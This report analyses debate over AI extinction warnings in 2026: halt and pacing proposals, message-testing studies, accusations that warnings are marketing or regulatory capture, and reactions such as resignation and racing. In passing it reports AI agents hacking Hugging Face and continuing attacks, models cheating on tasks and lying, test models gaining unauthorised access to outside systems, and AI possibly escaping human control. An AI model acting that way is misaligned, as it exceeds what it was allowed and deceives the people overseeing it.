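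*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

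By then, Anthropic had slowed its own development a little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The delay is significant if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The waiting period is less significant. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, it would wait 56 days in total, and its researchers could use the previous model in the meantime.

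Some advocates who welcome these steps think they fall far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he rejects Amodei's theory that a careful leading company makes its competitors safer. He argues that a leading company also makes its competitors move faster, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

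Other advocates mainly want legal standards. After Coxon resigned, Public Citizen complained in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that the United States had no comprehensive AI law and no agency able to investigate serious incidents, and argued that voluntary pauses were not enough. Yet in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main legislators behind what they considered the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called for coordination between companies, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That suggests they did not think their own laws would be enough.

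*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause automatically when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. This principle is easy to accept because it leaves open the harder question of how dangerous an ability must be to justify a pause.

### The argument for a halt

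The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published one of the most detailed plans for stopping advanced AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue roughly as follows.

1. Building superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it would carry an unacceptable risk of human extinction. Even 10% would be far too high.
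2. Developers are on course to build it before they know how to align it.
3. A long halt, possibly lasting decades, would give people time to solve the problem.
4. The United States and China could lead an agreement that verified the halt and enforced it worldwide.
5. The danger avoided would outweigh the benefits lost.
6. So governments should halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue.

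The first two premises come from the argument behind the warnings, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may see no need to go further. Scher and colleagues support the second premise by pointing to easier problems that developers have not solved. For instance, users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie.

The third premise depends on what researchers would do during a pause. Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about alignment from models that weak. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers would have plenty to study during a pause in 2026, and his objection to the 2023 proposal would not apply. His case against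 stopping now has to rest on rivals, lost benefits and his belief that developers can build AI safely as they go.

Scher and colleagues raise a different problem with this premise. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when it is too late to recover from a failure. Researchers couldn't observe those problems during a halt, so they would have to solve them in theory or find weaker models that show something similar. That might take decades or might not work at all. Scher and colleagues respond that uncertainty about how hard these problems are is a reason to prepare for a long halt, and that moving ahead would not make a mistake any easier to survive.

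They also argue that governments shouldn't wait for clearer danger signs, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control what people do with it, which takes much more intrusive inspection than preventing the training.

#### Rivals and enforcement

If only one company stops developing advanced AI, its competitors can get ahead, a problem named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A conditional promise like the one Trazzi requested would reduce this risk because DeepMind would stop only if the others did, but someone would have to check that the others had stopped.

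Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They see this as a reason to make the halt global rather than abandon it.

Their plan relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Training runs of more than 10^24 calculations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Inspectors would have to supervise any collection of chips more powerful than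 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. The authors use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 calculations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. With a factor of six, this would take about two and a half years. The plan therefore also bans some research, which the authors admit would normally be a bad idea. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, and a secret government project would not need many researchers.

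The coalition would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project, which raises the dangers of using force against a rival state's data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to do any of this and propose building up to it in stages. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's November essay. This could be a first stage, though it falls far short of letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

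A system that tracks chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. The authors answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This reply should appeal most to readers who think alignment will succeed, because nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence. Readers who share the authors' pessimism about alignment face a choice between some risk of tyranny and a greater risk of extinction.

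#### Lost benefits

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that people can die because a cure comes too late. If he is right about the cures, halting AI development for several decades could lead to a very large number of preventable deaths.

How much a halt would set back medicine depends on which AI systems researchers need. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models in use and allow specialised AI for safe purposes. A halt would delay few cures if researchers can find most of them with those tools, but many if they need something close to superintelligence. In that case, people would die waiting, and their deaths are much easier to imagine than a 10% risk. Scher and colleagues accept that some benefits would be lost but don't estimate how many, which makes their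 fifth premise hard to assess for anyone who thinks the risk is moderate.

### Whether extinction warnings change minds

Most of these proposals need public support, so it matters whether warnings of extinction persuade anyone. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people believed before and after the event.

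About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot weaknesses in what they heard.

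The study can't show how well such events work in general. It had no control group, and people who had just spent an hour with Soares may have wanted to agree with him. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. The audience had also chosen to hear a talk about extinction, and its median estimate before the talk was already ten times that of AI researchers, though the question included the assumption that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

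Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain provide better evidence. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, at least as far as people's worries go, but it doesn't show whether politicians or journalists neglect those problems.

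The source of a warning also seems to matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which liberals and conservatives continuously rated messages as they listened. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the references to the three men with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of, and found a "sizable persuasive effect".

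Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and it doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that an event would persuade people who distrust technology executives. In the first round, people also supported policies such as government testing and an emergency off switch whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may be able to win voters' support for rules that would reduce the risk without convincing them that extinction is likely.

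### Whether they make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is the wrong subject for a mass campaign. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

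Their main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last.

This method ranks messages well but can't show how many people each one would persuade. An extinction message could get thousands of people to sign a petition and still rank last. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower a whole theme's ranking, and according to the paper this happened to mental health. The abstract overstates the result by calling extinction the worst theme "across all demographics", when the paper's own breakdown puts it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Although jobs ranked first, people in the focus groups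 rarely connected losing a job to AI with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The authors also have an interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Organisations that run or advise on campaigns could gain work if funders accept that campaigns about everyday harms are more effective. But the authors take the risk of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

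A randomised trial supports their main conclusion. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, published results on the Effective Altruism Forum from 3,467 British adults who had read about different harms from AI. The group had sought funding on Manifund, in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to find messages that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, so it had an incentive to find an effective message but not to favour a particular one. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

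The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. But extinction came last in both countries under different methods, so poor wording is unlikely to be the only cause. The results are less consistent on which harm to emphasize instead. Jobs came first in the United States and well behind the environment in Britain, but the American survey did not test environmental messages.

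The forum post also compares the 300 people at PauseAI's march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that stopped a data centre. This is much weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes a minute while joining a march can take all day, and a town council can cancel a building far more easily than a march in London can stop a global industry.

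Both message tests were also done before the Hugging Face attack. If extinction warnings did badly because extinction seemed remote, the attack may have made them more persuasive, as the Engagious focus groups suggest, but no randomised test has yet shown whether it did. The best message may also depend on the audience, since ControlAI won parliamentarians' support with extinction warnings.

Campaigning on everyday harms could still reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. Local opposition to data centres may slow AI development directly. According to the forum post, this opposition stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025, though some of that may move elsewhere. But laws prompted by public complaints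 usually address only the problem people complained about. A law that kept children away from companion chatbots might satisfy the parents who campaigned for it and leave companies free to train a superintelligence.

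## Commercial hustle and the charge that warnings are advertising

Advocates need people to believe they are sincere, but in Politico's September 2026 poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing. They had some reason for suspicion, because Hubinger backed Coxon about ten weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", ahead of an offering that might value the company at $2 trillion. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach", according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026).

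People who call the warnings marketing may mean any of these claims:

- AI companies don't believe their own warnings and give them in order to sell.
- The companies believe the warnings, which work as advertising anyway.
- Other businesses make money from the alarm.

Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others. Coxon could be completely sincere and still raise the price of Anthropic's shares. A company selling bunkers could profit from a warning that hurt every AI developer. A warning that happens to help a seller is commercial hustle only if someone uses it to make money, sincerely or not.

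### How a warning could sell AI

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the best recent version of the advertising argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues roughly as follows.

1. A technology that could end humanity would have to be extremely powerful.
2. Investors and customers will pay more for a technology they think is extremely powerful.
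3. AI companies have spent so much that they need people to pay a great deal.
4. So extinction warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

Serazio thinks the same warning can be both alarm and advertising, and he doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails.

But a dangerous tool isn't always useful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking, but they got in each other's way and kept attacking when it no longer helped their scores. A manager who read about them might conclude that AI is very powerful and that she shouldn't give it access to her accounts.

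Warnings also hurt the companies that make them, because they make strict laws and public hostility more likely. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this harm is obvious. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he compares AI companies to a firm whose microwave cooks your food perfectly but also paralyses your family. Gioino (2026) adds in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines found raising a fear about their own product worse than keeping quiet. The political damage was visible by October, when Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a liability.

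Whether a warning helps an AI company on balance probably depends on who hears it. Customers buy what AI can do now, while the warnings are about future systems. Investors pay for future profits, so they have more reason to be excited by a claim that AI will soon be far more capable. Serazio's own research fits this. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Companies apparently prefer to advertise help with tasks such as book clubs and eulogies when they are trying to reach ordinary customers.

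People outside the companies can also advertise AI by accident. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims about a technology but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that investors love the overblown claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating that claim.

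The idea is useful, but calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the seller is exaggerating. If AI could become powerful enough to escape human control, a critic who says so is describing it accurately. The term therefore can't help anyone decide whether an extinction warning is true.

### The charge of regulatory capture

A company might also use warnings to get laws that hurt its competitors. *Regulatory capture* usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but in the AI debate people mostly use the term for rules shaped to favour established firms.

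On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a published talk in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He went further after Coxon resigned, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). In December he also called Amodei's plan for legislation regulatory capture (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

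Rules can have this effect. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on audits. That is 10% of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. The large company may gain more than it spends if the law drives the startup out of business.

Amodei replied a week after Sacks's first post. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reports that he stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including a preference for one national standard over differing state laws. Anthropic supported California's law, SB 53, because it didn't think it could wait for Congress.

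His most relevant point, reported in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, was that Anthropic supported SB 53 only after it exempted all but the biggest developers. Only companies that earn more than $500 million a year have to publish their safety protocols, so the startup in the example would be exempt. SB 53 is therefore a poor example of a law that crushes small competitors.

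This reply doesn't rule out commercial motives for later proposals. A limit on the speed of AI development might protect the leading company from being overtaken, but a company that was behind might also welcome a limit, to gain time. The Daily Wire's conservative commentary *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* accuses Anthropic of this second motive, saying that it wanted regulation because OpenAI was beating it. If a company can have a motive whether it is ahead or behind, we can infer very little from its place in the race. It is more useful to look at the rules themselves: which companies they exempt, how much they cost a small firm, and whether they stop the company that proposed them from doing something it wants to do.

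The accusers also have interests. 404 Media says the charge would be more convincing if it didn't come from Sacks and Musk, who had found a better way to shape AI policy for their own companies and investments by working directly for the president. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) names Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, among the critics Amodei was answering that June. Nvidia makes the chips companies use to train AI, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

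### Whether the speakers mean it

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that this was "not a marketing stunt". Someone staging a stunt would also deny it, but Coxon gave up his shares by leaving. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, which noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety had presumably left after their shares vested.

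Suppose there are 200 AI researchers, half of whom believe that AI could kill everyone. Warning the public has no downside for them and pleases their boss, so 60 of the believers and 60 of the others do it. Of the 120 warnings, 60 are sincere. Someone who hears one should therefore think it 50% likely that the speaker believes AI could kill everyone, the same as before the warning.

Now suppose that a researcher has to give up valuable shares in order to speak. Perhaps ten of the believers would still do it, but only one of the others, who wants to be famous. Of these 11 warnings, ten are sincere, or about 91%. What matters is how much likelier a sincere person is than an insincere one to act in this way:

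odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance that a sincere person would do it ÷ chance that an insincere person would)

The ratio in brackets is 1 for free warnings, which leaves the odds unchanged, and 10 for costly ones, which turns even odds into ten to one.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could still gain if extinction warnings make all frontier AI look more valuable. However, he also called OpenAI reckless, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to promote its shares. If the remaining shares make his sacrifice small enough that three of the insincere researchers would accept it instead of one, the chance of sincerity falls to 10 in 13, or about 77%. These numbers are invented, but giving up the Anthropic shares does make his sincerity more likely.

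It is harder to judge whether Coxon's colleagues were sincere when they publicly agreed with him. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, and presumably any shares they had, so they gave up less by agreeing than Coxon did by leaving. The best evidence of Hubinger's sincerity is his written admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A salesman might boast that his product was dangerously powerful, but he would normally add that his company knew how to control it.

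The age of the warnings also counts against the idea that companies invented them to sell shares. Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed on the public, but Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before Altman and others founded OpenAI and seven years before Anthropic existed. Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, which quotes the remark, allows that he may have been joking. Even so, the remark shows that he was talking about extinction long before he had shares in a frontier developer to sell, and that he already linked it with business opportunities. Companies could still be using an older idea as advertising.

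The Daily Wire argues as strongly as anyone that the resignation was insincere, calling it "an op". It points out that Coxon had only just joined Anthropic and had arranged an exclusive story in The Wall Street Journal. Officers of three AI policy groups shared his post within about 15 minutes. All three groups had links to money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a leading investor in Anthropic.

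These facts suggest that Coxon planned his announcement, but sincere people plan announcements too. Groups that campaign for AI regulation would want to share a post like his regardless of who funded them. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with any third party. Marcus, who is sceptical of extinction warnings, found no real evidence for the rumour that Coxon was a Democratic operative. He also thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee when he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

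Even proof that Coxon was lying wouldn't show that AI is safe. A roofer makes money by telling people that their roof is about to leak, but they can check by looking at the roof. The Daily Wire accepts this, saying that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously even if the people raising them have bad motives. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim and have to decide how far to trust it, as when a company describes the abilities of a model that only its own staff have seen. Outsiders depend less on a company's word for the Hugging Face attack, because researchers from other organisations examined the transcripts.

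Coxon gave up his shares, which suggests that he sincerely believes AI could kill everyone, but he could still be wrong.

### Whether alarm brings in money

Marcus claims that a decade of extinction talk has mainly made the frontier developers richer and more powerful. He writes that "VCs [venture capitalists] toss in billions more" whenever people scream that AI will kill everyone. The warnings could have this effect even if every one of them is sincere.

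Warnings haven't frightened investors away. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus for potential shareholders, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a company growing as fast as Anthropic would attract investors whatever its staff said about human extinction. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz considered even that growth disappointing.

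The prospectus, published on 26 October, is better evidence of what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear. It includes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no other company in modern history has gone so far in an offering. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But length proves little, since the risk section for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers and poses no such threat, has 50,400. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

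American companies have to tell investors about important risks and can face lawsuits if they don't, so a worried company and a cynical one would both include such a warning, as with the free warnings in the example above. The way Anthropic presented the warning is more revealing. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot", apparently because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. If its leaders believed that fear of extinction sold shares, they had reason to emphasize the danger there. But lawyers also shape these documents, and a company can emphasize the danger more in meetings with investors.

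Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus also helps Serazio's side. He thinks it puts recursive self-improvement, the process that people like Coxon fear most, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. Investors can therefore find the technology's power exciting without hearing about extinction, and it is hard to tell how much the warning adds to that excitement.

Share prices are another way to test the charge that warnings are advertising. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman and others supported him, and markets reacted on the Monday. The closing prices below come from CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026), and the morning prices come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

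| Company | Change on 14 September 2026 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Micron (chips) | −5.3% | At the close |
| Nvidia (chips) | −3.4% | At the close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | In the morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | In the morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | In the morning |
| Alphabet (Google) | Almost +2% | In the morning |

The pattern makes sense if investors were thinking about spending. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips, while Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and profit from those they already had. So investors were probably reacting more to a possible slowdown than to the danger of extinction, which they had no sensible way to trade on. There was also other bad news that day, as oil passed $108 a barrel and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%.

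This evidence can't settle Marcus's claim, because Anthropic and OpenAI were still private. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which both own part of Anthropic, moved in opposite directions. The evidence does show that a call to slow down can benefit people other than those who make it. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, raised $5 billion that weekend, and the analyst Dan Ives argued that Meta and others could use any pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

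Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 but closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

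Those who agree with Marcus can cite the record sum, and those who agree with Smith can cite the disappointment. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put the company's value at over $1.3 trillion, far below the $2 trillion people had expected. CBS News reported a value briefly above $2 trillion, presumably because it counted more shares. American share indexes had just fallen to a seven-month low, and Huang had resigned from Nvidia in a scandal the week before. Nobody can say what the shares would have sold for if Coxon had stayed quiet. It would be more informative to show investors two descriptions of the same company, one with an extinction warning and one without, and ask what they would pay.

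The evidence so far shows that investors will put enormous sums into a company whose staff say it might help cause human extinction, but not that they invest because of the warnings.

### Sellers outside the AI companies

Some businesses with no AI model of their own do sell extinction warnings, most obviously publishers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a warning as its title, and Marcus called the book "wildly popular". Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for many years, so he did not invent it to sell the book. Publishing it was advocacy for him and Soares and business for their publisher, and those motives are compatible.

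News organisations also make money from the attention that warnings attract. Fortune ended Roytburg's article about falling shares with a promotion for its own interview with Altman. Fortune told readers that he thought AI beyond human control was "absolutely" possible, and invited them to watch or listen. An editor may promote such an interview both because they think it is important and because they want the audience.

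Investment advisers are a weaker example. The phrase "doomsday trade" comes from a headline, and the two analysts Roytburg quotes were not promoting fear. Luria doubted the slowdown was real, because no company had announced a halt to training, and Ives thought others would take up the spending. Anyone who bet against chipmakers on the Friday would have made money on the Monday, but that doesn't mean the people giving the warnings had done so.

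Warnings of extinction give insurers little to sell, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told its investors the damage from even smaller catastrophes might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. An insurer could still sell cover for an ordinary AI accident or hack, and a security firm could sell protection against one, without mentioning extinction.

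Documented cases of companies selling bunkers specifically on the fear of AI are hard to find, although shelter builders are the sellers people most readily imagine using the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Their advertising would have to mention that threat, or something close to it. A bunker would also be a doubtful purchase for anyone who fully accepted the warning, because an AI capable of killing everyone else could presumably kill the people inside too.

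## Giving up, racing ahead and welcoming the end

Someone who fully accepts the warning may conclude that neither a bunker nor anything else would help. Wood mentions this reaction on dw2 only to advise against it. He suggests that hope is better than despair, and quotes Goertzel's remark that despondence is "unwarranted and unproductive". Despondence is unwarranted if the odds are better than the despondent person thinks, and unproductive if it stops people from doing useful work, so it could easily be one without the other.

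### Resignation and "Death with Dignity"

Resignation here means believing that disaster is likely and that trying to prevent it is nearly useless. A resigned person has thought about what to do and found nothing worth doing, unlike someone who ignores what their belief implies.

The best-known text on the subject is Yudkowsky's post on the forum LessWrong of 1 April 2022, which announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should instead help it to die with slightly more dignity. He told readers to keep working, even though the strategy sounds like advice to give up.

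He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so any project that doubles the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. This might keep someone motivated when the situation looks hopeless, but projects with equal scores can save very different numbers of lives. In a world of 8 billion people, the first project saves 8 million on average and the second about 1.3 billion. Even 8 million is a lot of people, so a very low chance of survival doesn't make effort useless unless no available project can change that chance.

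Most of Yudkowsky's practical advice was about staying honest and sane. He warned people not to justify adopting an implausible plan by saying that everyone is doomed if it fails, because people who reason like this soon lose touch with reality. He opposed lying to keep others calm. He also opposed drastic unethical acts, which he thought wouldn't save the world anyway. He admitted that he had partly burned himself out and was working a little less hard. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether this is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", but makes it fairly clear that he is serious.

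Many readers disliked the post. One replied that "dignity" was emotionally equivalent to giving up, and that he would not fight nearly as hard for it as for survival. Another didn't see how it would make anyone happier or more productive, and a third suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism". But one reader wrote that the post had helped convince them to start working on alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to take care of it. We can't tell from these comments which effect was more common, because people who gave up after reading the post had little reason to comment.

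By late 2026, some people who expected a catastrophe sounded surprisingly calm about it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that Hubinger mentioned possible extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid". He also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether through death, enslavement or side effects such as war. Wennerberg objects that such claims are buried in dry qualifications.

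In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a large AI company who told her that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that a benevolent AI would probably end up ruling us. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo thought he "sounded resigned".

People who sound calm can still be frightened in private, and a researcher who felt the full horror of the subject every day might not last long in the job. These remarks also don't show whether anyone has stopped saving for retirement or decided against having children. But Teslo's example does show that people who are resigned can still act, since the man had given up on stopping superintelligence and was helping to build it.

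### Building it first

Other builders are far from resigned. They think they can make the outcome better by getting there before someone worse.

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one company does.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine how safe it is.
3. A careful company would make it safer than its rivals would.
4. So a careful company should try to build it first.

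Musk made a version of this argument in July 2023, four months after the open letter he had signed called for a pause. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that AGI seemed to be coming anyway, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and spectators have little influence. He also didn't want one company to dominate. In February 2023, Altman had written that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, but so could "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead". According to Coxon, staff at Anthropic believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

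The argument leaves out how joining the race could make it more dangerous. Suppose a careless company is on course to win, and there is a 30% chance that its superintelligence would wipe out humanity. If a careful company entered, it would have an even chance of winning, and the risk from its superintelligence would be 20%. Its entry would therefore lower the overall risk to 25% if nothing else changed. But a closer race leaves both companies less time for testing. If the hurry adds more than five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk will be higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

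The industry's history partly supports the critics. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all spoke of safety when they started, and each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about. Defenders can reply that others would have raced anyway, and that companies at the frontier can study the most capable models and be heard when they ask for a slowdown. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

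The first premise is also partly self-fulfilling, since each company may carry on only because it expects the others to.

Musk later described his change of mind in a post quoted by PC Gamer: "I resisted AI for too long. Living in denial. Now it is game on." By "denial" he apparently meant refusing to accept that AI was coming, which is almost the reverse of what Wood meant by the word. In August 2026 Musk was still explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore could not make sense of his reason (*Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, 2026).

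Racing is hard to place in Wood's classification because its supporters also say they want to change the odds. His "hustle" category could therefore include both engineers at frontier developers and the people who protest outside their offices. This report defines advocacy more narrowly, excluding attempts to build a dangerous system before someone else does.

### Accepting the gamble

Wood classifies the view that one in ten is "fine odds" as a form of trust. But a person can accept those odds without trusting anyone if the alternative looks worse.

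In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery than playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

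(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

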